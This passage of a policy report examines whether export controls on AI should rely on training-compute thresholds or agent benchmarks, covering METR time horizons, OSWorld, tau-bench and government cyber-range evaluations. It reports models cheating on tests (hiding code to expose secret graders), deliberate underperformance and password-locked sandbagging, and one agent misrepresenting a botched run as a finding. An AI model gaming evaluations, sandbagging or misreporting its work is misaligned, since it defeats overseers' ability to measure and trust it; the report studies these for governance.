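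An official who mistakenly used the sparse model's total parameters in the formula would get 3.6 × 10²⁶, forty times the true figure and well above both thresholds. The developer could also cross the EU's threshold by training the model on 12% more text, which would probably change its abilities very little.

Real models look much like the hypothetical one. *The LLM Mirage* cites DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as state-of-the-art Chinese models trained on chips that complied with US export rules. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, excluding the later training that turned it into R1. Tencent's figures for Hunyuan-Large (52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion tokens) give about 2.2 × 10²⁴. Both models were well below the European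 threshold and even further below the American one.

### Why a count of operations is attractive

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for using compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can quantify it and know it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They wanted governments to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide from compute alone what a developer must do.

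Classifying AI by scale gives early warning. Developers set a compute budget before training begins, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted, so they know months ahead whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. Early warning matters more to a safety regulator, who may want protections in place during training, than to an export licensing officer, who needs an answer only before the weights leave the country. Deemed exports are the exception, because a foreign engineer in an American laboratory may have access to the weights during training. The diffusion rule mostly avoided that problem by exempting people who work for companies based in the United States or a partner country.

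Training compute is easy to check, too. An auditor has a second way to calculate it, which is to multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed the developer achieved, and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of their peak, reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. A developer that reported a much smaller run would have to account for the remaining chip time. Capability tests, by contrast, can miss what a model can do if it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) or if the testers fail to draw out its abilities (weak elicitation).

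But a developer's own records are much better than anything an outsider can see. If a company does not publish its token count or active parameters, a foreign government can only estimate them.

### How well compute predicts ability

The correlation between scale and capability behind these rules is strong under certain conditions. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, and later at OpenAI, found that language models improved smoothly and predictably as developers increased the parameters, data and compute together. They mainly measured how well a model predicts text. Predicting a particular dangerous skill from scale is much less certain, and Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that people overestimate their ability to predict which skills will appear at which scale.

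The Bureau of Industry and Security found a general consensus that models perform better with more compute "given a fixed model architecture". But developers keep changing their architectures and methods, and the bureau acknowledged in the same document that developers of closed models had used private algorithmic advances to get more ability from the same resources.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace continued, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 could be matched two years later with about 1.3 × 10²⁵, or between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ across the plausible range. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses more and more models as capable as the ones it was meant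 to cover.

One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, released in 2023, which the far smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. The comparison is often used to argue against classifying models by parameter count, and it also counts against classifying them by compute. By the formula, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, while training Llama on 15 trillion took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many.

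Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the link further because the new model gets some of the benefit of compute that somebody else used. 4E091 therefore counts some of that compute. If more than 10% of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single other model, the operations that generated the data count towards the new model's total. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the operations that trained it count as well.

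Suppose a company trains a small model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, partly on text from its own closed model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If that text makes up 9% of the small model's training data, the small model's official total is 5 × 10²⁴ and it does not need a licence. At 11%, the closed model's operations are counted too, which raises the total about fortyfold, to more than 2 × 10²⁶, and the small model needs a licence.

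The 10% threshold is also too high for the kind of distillation that has mattered most. In January 2025, DeepSeek further trained existing small models on about 800,000 outputs from R1. One of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The extra training was a tiny fraction of the small models' earlier training, so R1 would not have counted under the rule even if it had been closed.

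None of the three texts counts the compute a model uses while it runs. By the Bureau's arithmetic, a forward pass takes two operations per active parameter, so a model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10¹¹ operations per token. An agent that produced a million tokens while looking for a way into a network would use 10¹⁷, a hundred-millionth of the EU's training threshold. Yet this compute can change the result a great deal. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) found that extra compute while answering could let a small model beat one 14 times larger, given the same total compute, on problems the small model already sometimes solved. On the hardest problems, more training remained the better use of compute, which supports treating scale as a rough guide to the upper end of ability.

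Training compute is an even poorer guide to what an agent can do. A chatbot and an agent built on the same weights have the same training compute, so classifying by scale puts them in the same category.

### Is compute a failed proxy?

Hooker concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds, as governments then used them, were short-sighted and likely to fail. She recommended thresholds that adjust as the technology changes and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. *The LLM Mirage*, published in January 2026, goes further and argues on security and political grounds that the whole approach is a mistake.

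The security argument against classifying AI by size is that militaries can get dangerous abilities from small systems. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on cheap boards roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip. Researchers in China have assembled a dataset, Zhousidun, for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Any compute threshold low enough to cover such models would also cover ordinary business software.

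A small program that finds destroyers in photographs is a good counterexample to the idea that only large models are dangerous, but it gives little support to a test based on a model's ability to take actions. The program makes no plans and uses no tools, so it would score close to zero on such a test. A control-list entry written for target recognition could cover it, and so could the existing rules on software specially designed for listed weapons. Defenders of compute thresholds for general-purpose models can also reply that the thresholds were never meant to replace those rules.

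The political argument is that a government can easily bargain away a threshold if it has never defined the harm it wants to prevent. When Commerce announced the end of the diffusion rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but said little about the misuse the rule was supposed to stop. In December 2025, the administration allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. *The LLM Mirage* attributes both decisions to the lack of an agreed test of danger against which officials could judge a change.

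The history is consistent with this argument, but also with other explanations. A new administration with different priorities might have dropped a capability threshold just as quickly, and a pass mark on a benchmark is as negotiable as a limit on computing operations. A clear definition of harm would, however, add a public record of what the government gave up when it relaxed the rule.

The paper proposes replacing compute with a definition of "AI weaponization" that does not depend on scale. It covers the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to create a decisive advantage in conflict, or to help materially with either. The capability must already be present or be achievable through trivial changes, so the definition excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military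 targets. The evidence would come from live benchmarks, which testers would keep updating.

This definition comes much closer to what governments fear, and it covers models that only give advice, such as one that designs a synthesis route for a nerve agent. But it has serious problems as a basis for licensing. An exporter cannot tell from a model's weights what a future user will intend. "Psychological harm" could cover many programs that write persuasive text. And someone would have to build the benchmarks and agree on which scores count, which US and European officials had put off by choosing compute.

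### How many models will cross the lines

A threshold that catches a handful of models today may catch hundreds in a few years, as happened with computers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶, with 90% confidence in each range. They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens of models were about to pass the EU's threshold suggests that this growth has begun.

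Together with algorithmic progress, this means that a fixed threshold increasingly covers models that have become ordinary and misses capable ones. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that record would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would keep a licensing office's workload manageable, but the threshold would depend on how much compute the leading developers use, not on how dangerous a model is. A model that can help someone break into a power company in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when a relative threshold may no longer cover it. Lifting controls on it by then would be justified only if defences had improved or buyers could get an equivalent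 model elsewhere, and the number of operations used in training is not evidence of either.

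## What agent benchmarks measure, and whether a law could use them

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. An evaluator gives the agent tools and an instruction, then checks the result, usually with a program. This tests ability more directly than counting training operations does, and China's draft list uses such scores. But a licensing office would also need scores that stay much the same when somebody else runs the test.

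### Operating a computer

OSWorld, a benchmark that Tianbao Xie and colleagues released in 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as spreadsheets, web browsers, email and image editors. Each task starts on a virtual computer in a prepared state, perhaps with a half-finished spreadsheet open. The agent receives an instruction in plain English and a screenshot. It clicks or types, receives a new screenshot, and continues until it declares the task finished or reaches the step limit. A script then checks the state of the machine, for example whether the right total is in the right cell, so an agent gets no credit for only describing the correct steps.

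People completed about 72% of OSWorld's tasks, and the best model of the time completed about 12%. Some attempts failed only because a website had changed or a script rejected a valid solution. The maintainers fixed about 300 such problems and released the corrected benchmark as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. OpenAI reported 75% on that version for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, slightly above the human figure. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had reported 63% for its open-weight Kimi K2.5 two months earlier.

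Developers have since moved on to OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company advertises the same skill for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars.

### Using tools under a company's rules

In tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, the agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. It receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and it talks with a customer played by another language model. A customer might ask to cancel a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable. The agent has to look up the booking, find the rule that applies and refuse, even if the customer argues. The evaluator's program compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent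 that gives in and cancels the ticket fails.

The benchmark also measures consistency. Its pass^k score is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. An agent with a 90% chance on every task would have a pass^8 score of 0.9⁸, or 43%. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 score on the shop tasks was below 25%. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on the telecoms tasks in τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured 93% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking.

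GAIA, an older test of tool use, has 466 questions with short factual answers. Finding them takes web searches, file reading and calculation. In 2023, people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. GAIA scores only the final answer, so an agent whose training data included the answer could pass without using a tool.

### Long tasks and METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by how long the tasks they can finish would take a skilled person. The agents themselves are usually several times faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

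METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times people and tests agents on the same tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours. If nobody has a usable time for a task, an expert estimates one. Evaluators then choose a scaffold on a small practice set, run the agent six times on each remaining task, and check suspicious runs by hand. All this takes at least a week or two.

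They fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task. The agent's 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve passes through even odds, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers as h × (1/4)^(1/β). Two hypothetical agents with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can differ a good deal:

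| | Steep curve (β = 1) | Shallow curve (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on a 1-hour task | 92% | 82% |
| Chance on a 12-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Chance on a 48-hour task | 20% | 30% |
| 80% horizon | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |

A business that wants to leave an agent unattended would prefer the steep curve, but an intruder who can keep trying might prefer the shallow one. Ten attempts with a 30% chance each would almost certainly produce at least one success if they were independent, but in practice they are not. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so repeated attempts would help only with the rest, where its results were mixed.

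*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were about five times shorter. Progress has since sped up. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), came with much longer tasks than before. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

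Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of about 54 minutes for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking and about 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When the research group Epoch AI compared the two kinds on cybersecurity benchmarks in October 2026, the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed ones had six or seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If general agent skills spread at the same pace, downloadable models would pass a fixed threshold within a year of the newest closed models passing it.

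### How far the ability to act depends on scale

An agent's score can rise severalfold while its model's weights, and so its training compute, stay the same. In 2024, John Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on real bug reports from open-source software. When the model received some of the files and had to write the fix in one go, it solved 1.3% of the problems. With SWE-agent, a scaffold that let it search files, edit them and run tests, it solved 12.5%. On a smaller set of the same problems, the model solved 11% with a plain command line and 18% with SWE-agent, so some of the gain came from letting the model act and the rest from the scaffold's design.

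Agents also score higher when they are allowed more steps. Anthropic's first computer-using model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 14.9% on OSWorld in October 2024, and 22% with more steps. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would produce gains like these. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which included tools and scaffolds, raised benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. On that estimate, a buyer could get a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations to perform as well on some tasks as one trained with 10²⁶, the US threshold.

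The effect may be smaller for recent models. In February 2026, METR compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and found no significant advantage for the commercial products. A basic loop with a command line may already bring out most of what a strong model can do on METR's tasks. A model with a basic scaffold would still do better than one with none, and any buyer can write a basic scaffold.

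Smaller models can also outperform larger ones. In May 2025, the French company Mistral released Devstral, a coding model with 24 billion parameters, which solved 46.8% of a checked set of the same kind of bug reports. In the same scaffold, it beat DeepSeek's V3-0324, which has 28 times as many parameters in total but, because it is a sparse model, only about one and a half times as many active ones. Mistral had trained Devstral specifically for this kind of work.

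These results support treating the ability to act as distinct from scale, though still dependent on it. The top models on agent benchmarks still come from companies with enormous computing budgets, and nobody has made a 24-billion-parameter model from 2025 do a week's work by giving it better tools. Scale seems to limit what an agent can do, while special training, scaffolds and running time determine how much of that it achieves. A rule based on compute would miss differences of the size that Yang and colleagues found, and one based on agent scores would catch them only if the evaluator had used the right scaffold.

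Even the order of the leading models depends on the kind of task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared two models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Of these two models, a law with a threshold of 165 would cover only Astra if it used the general index and only Fable if it used the software scores.

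### How much a score moves when the analysis changes

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly redrawing the tasks at random and refitting the curve to see how much the estimate varies. The interval is wide because the suite has few tasks near the top of the range. After METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had 31 long tasks, only 5 of which had measured human times.

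The estimate also depends on decisions made after the test. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the Opus 4.6 result under several reasonable alternatives. Suppose a law had required a licence for any agent with a 50% horizon above 10 hours. The last two rows below apply the average changes METR found for recent models.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes | Yes |
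| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | No |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours | No |
| Choose a different shape of curve | As little as about 8 hours | Depends on the curve |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours | Yes |
| Correct for errors in human times | About 8 hours, very uncertain | Probably not |

The third row implies that a developer could get below the 10-hour limit by making its product more reliable. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower. A version that never failed them would be strictly better, and its 80% horizon would almost double to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9.

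METR points out that most reasonable choices stay within the published interval, and that the selection of tasks matters more than the statistics. That is reassuring to a researcher tracking a trend over several years, but an exporter checking one model against one threshold needs much more precision. The computer-speed formulas were crude, but two engineers with the same specification got the same number. A legislator could require a licence only when the lower end of the interval exceeds the limit, which would have let Opus 4.6 through because its lower end was 5.3 hours. Requiring one whenever the upper end exceeds the limit would have caught Opus 4.6, at 66 hours, and probably some much weaker models with wide intervals. Either rule would at least settle in advance who bears the risk of error, though it would not improve the measurement.

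### Saturation and leaked tasks

A benchmark saturates when the best agents solve nearly everything in it. METR has warned since May 2026 that its Time Horizon 1.1 suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and the suite was unable to separate the top models well before then. Saturation is a serious problem for research, but it matters less for a law with a fixed pass mark, because the test only has to be reliable near that mark. If the pass mark is 70%, an agent that solves 98% of the test has clearly passed.

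By the time a test saturates, agents that pass it are ordinary products, so officials would want a higher limit than the test could measure. They would need new tasks, new measurements of how long people take to do them, and a way to convert the old limit to the new scale. US officials changed the formula for computer speed once in about 15 years, whereas OSWorld has had three versions in little more than two years, and METR replaced or extended its task suite twice in 2026.

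Publishing the tasks creates another problem, since a developer may train on them by accident or on purpose. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but changed most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from the five tasks in METR's suite that are from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, while the previous model never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores look legitimate because the model is generally good at that type of work. The drop more likely shows that a handful of tasks can change a result by hours than that Anthropic trained on them.

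A government could keep all its tasks secret, as METR does with most of its own. But exporters could not then classify their own products, and would have to wait for an official result before signing a contract. They would also have to trust that a test they had never seen was sound. That is a lot to ask, given that Epoch AI's latest reviews, according to Mantell and Stewart, found one benchmark sound and three flawed, with too little information to judge four others.

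### Who builds the scaffold, and what counts as cheating

A legal test would have to specify the number of attempts and the budget of time or tokens, as well as the scaffold and its tools. Companies want the set-up that produces the highest score when they advertise, but would want the one that produces the lowest when they seek a licence exemption. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, notes that OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra compared a 99.9% result on an interactive reasoning benchmark with older models' results under less favourable conditions. Astra's set-up preserved its reasoning between steps. Customers may well use the product this way, but part of the difference in scores could come from the set-up.

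Fixing one official scaffold would make scores comparable, but buyers could use a better one. Letting evaluators search for the best scaffold would bring the score closer to what a buyer could achieve, but it would then depend on the evaluator's skill and budget. Open-weight models are harder to test because METR first has to find a hosting company that runs them correctly, and a badly hosted model scores below its real ability.

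Agents can also raise their scores without solving the task. METR (2026) began a time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than for any other public model in the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Scoring them as failures makes sense for measuring honest software work, but breaking into a test environment is also evidence of the kind of ability that worries export officials, so a benchmark that scores it as zero would understate the risk.

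### Models that fail on purpose

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models were better at recognising tests in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of chats.

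A model's ability to recognise a test is harmful only if the model then behaves differently. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research (2024) found that this can happen. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems and left a document in its files stating that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The researchers had built the situation to tempt the model, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary evaluations. But a published export threshold would create a similar situation for every capable model, since the law would be in its training data.

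A developer could also train a model to fail deliberately. Teun van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the prompt included a password, while their scores on general tests stayed about the same. An exporter could give a customer the password after the licensing office had finished testing the model.

Evaluators have some defences against models that deliberately underperform. In 2025, METR used an AI monitor to read GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely, but its confidence came partly from OpenAI's answers to a checklist (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR (2026) also relied on the developer when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based that judgment mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language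 model, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. Companies have cooperated with these evaluations voluntarily, but a licensing office would ask for the same help from a company that stood to lose sales by giving it.

### Benchmarks and real work

Models with high benchmark scores have not done equally good work in practice. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Every task still counted as failed because a manager would have rejected or revised the work. In a small experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer,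 then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch repeated the study in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its benchmark index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the staff standard on any task.

Epoch dropped one task because Fable 5.1 could already make an acceptable basic chart most of the time, so the 11 remaining tasks lean towards what agents cannot yet do. But other evaluations also found that agents fail at many tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) describes a University of California, Berkeley benchmark on which agents completed only about one in four work tasks in July. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included tasks that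 call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that for the same models at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times longer than Google's. The benchmark horizons were extrapolated from Epoch's index, not measured by METR, so some of the difference may come from the method. Even a fivefold gap would matter to a company that needed a licence because its agent had a benchmark horizon of a working week, when customers could trust it with only a day's work.

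However, the benchmarks may not exaggerate danger by the same factor. Agents do best on tasks where a program can tell success from failure, because developers can train them on such tasks by trial and error. Breaking into a server is such a task, since the intruder either gets in or does not, but designing a clear graphic is not. The weaknesses that Epoch found may therefore limit agents' ability to replace office workers more than their ability to attack computer networks.

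### A good assistant or a weapon

None of these benchmarks is designed to measure military or criminal usefulness. OSWorld tests whether an agent can handle a spreadsheet, and an agent that scores 75% is a better office assistant than one that scores 40%. It may also be better at operating a stolen account, but the score doesn't show how much better. Tau-bench is even less suited to measuring danger, because it rewards agents for obeying the rules. An agent that ignored the airline's policy whenever a customer insisted would score badly, and so might count as less sensitive under a law that used the test.

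METR's suite is closer to what officials worry about because it includes cybersecurity tasks, but the published time horizon combines them with software engineering and machine learning tasks in a single figure. Newer benchmarks are broader still. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers cybersecurity and biology alongside finance, law and chip design, and the best model scores 12%. If the best model scores 20% next year, the total alone will not show whether it is better at attacking networks or at reviewing contracts.

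## Cyber-attack capability in tests and in real incidents

Computer intrusion is the field where an AI system's ability to act should matter most. Written instructions for breaking into a network are of little use to someone who cannot carry them out, but an agent can try a step, read the error message and try something else. The evidence is also unusually good, because governments and companies have tested models on attacks for several years. In 2025 and 2026, models also broke into real organisations, in several cases without anyone intending it.

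### From multiple-choice questions to simulated networks

The simplest cyber tests check knowledge. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues released nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, which a model answers without operating a computer. GPT-4 got about 55% right. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute moved on to practical exercises, and then to simulated networks, as models improved.

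In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Grading is simple because the agent either has the text or doesn't. *Cybench* (2024) took 40 exercises from competitions for human hackers and measured difficulty by the fastest team's time, which was almost 25 hours for the hardest exercise. The agent worked on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common security tools. Without hints, the best models of 2024 solved only exercises that the fastest team had finished within 11 minutes, though most attempts at those succeeded.

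Organisers of hacking exercises usually plant the flaws, but *CyberGym* (2025) tested AI agents on 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to write a test that reproduces the flaw. The best agents succeeded on about 20% of the tasks in 2025.

Reproducing a flaw often only requires crashing the program. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can go further and turn 898 known flaws into working attacks on software with the usual modern defences. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives credit for partial progress. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and sets 16 milestones for each, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

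A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to attack from beginning to end. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to control all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. An earlier paper on the same range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gave an estimate of 14 hours. The difference would matter for a law that set its limit in hours of human work. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

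### What models achieved in 2026

The same paper compared seven models on the two ranges. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

AISI has since run longer attempts of up to 100 million tokens. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the leading Chinese model, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, released the model in July and planned to publish its weights later that month.

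| Model | Weights | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | Up to 7 in 10 |

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack in The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

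Ten attempts are too few to show on their own that the later version of Mythos Preview was better, since the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes and about 26% to 88% for six. Its success on Cooling Tower makes that more likely. If it was better, a developer considerably increased a model's ability to carry out attacks without changing the product's name, so a licence would have to specify the version.

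The ExploitBench results show that a model's legal classification can depend on whether a test counts partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but only for partial progress. It never reached the final milestone, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20. A law with a pass mark of 30% would have listed Kimi K3, but not if it counted only complete attacks.

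GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has surpassed what several of these tests can measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, although OpenAI suspects that old flaws in the training data inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers.

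OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both with strong defences. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Astra developed its attack on the operating system in under 12 hours.

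On this evidence OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level of its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. This is the closest thing to a function-specific test of action that a company has applied to its own product. OpenAI needed more than three weeks to classify the model, despite having full access to it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and OpenAI confirmed that level on 1 September.

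Irregular, an outside evaluator, got a more mixed result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on 226 challenges that use real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the hardest group and did not succeed against any fully hardened target, the kind OpenAI's definition covers. The set-ups may explain part of the difference. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working in parallel), while Irregular ran its tests without the public internet. If the Critical level were a legal threshold, an exporter and a licensing office could both test honestly and still disagree about whether Astra had crossed it.

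### How well simpler tests predict performance on a network

Indirect evidence suggests that knowledge questions predict little about whether a model can carry out an attack. GPT-4 answered more than half of Li and colleagues' questions, but GPT-4o, a later model, completed fewer than two of the 32 steps on AISI's range. An agent presumably needs to know how attacks work to carry them out, but that knowledge is far from sufficient.

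Practical exercises are a better guide, though they still rank models differently from the ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on the ranges and on 70 narrow tasks that each test one skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at every level of difficulty, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. It also cannot tell whether these models got stuck because they lacked a hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going. This uncertainty is a problem for lawmakers because a function-specific entry would target the hacking skill, while an action test would target the planning.

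Narrow tasks no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Only Mythos Preview completed both cyber ranges.

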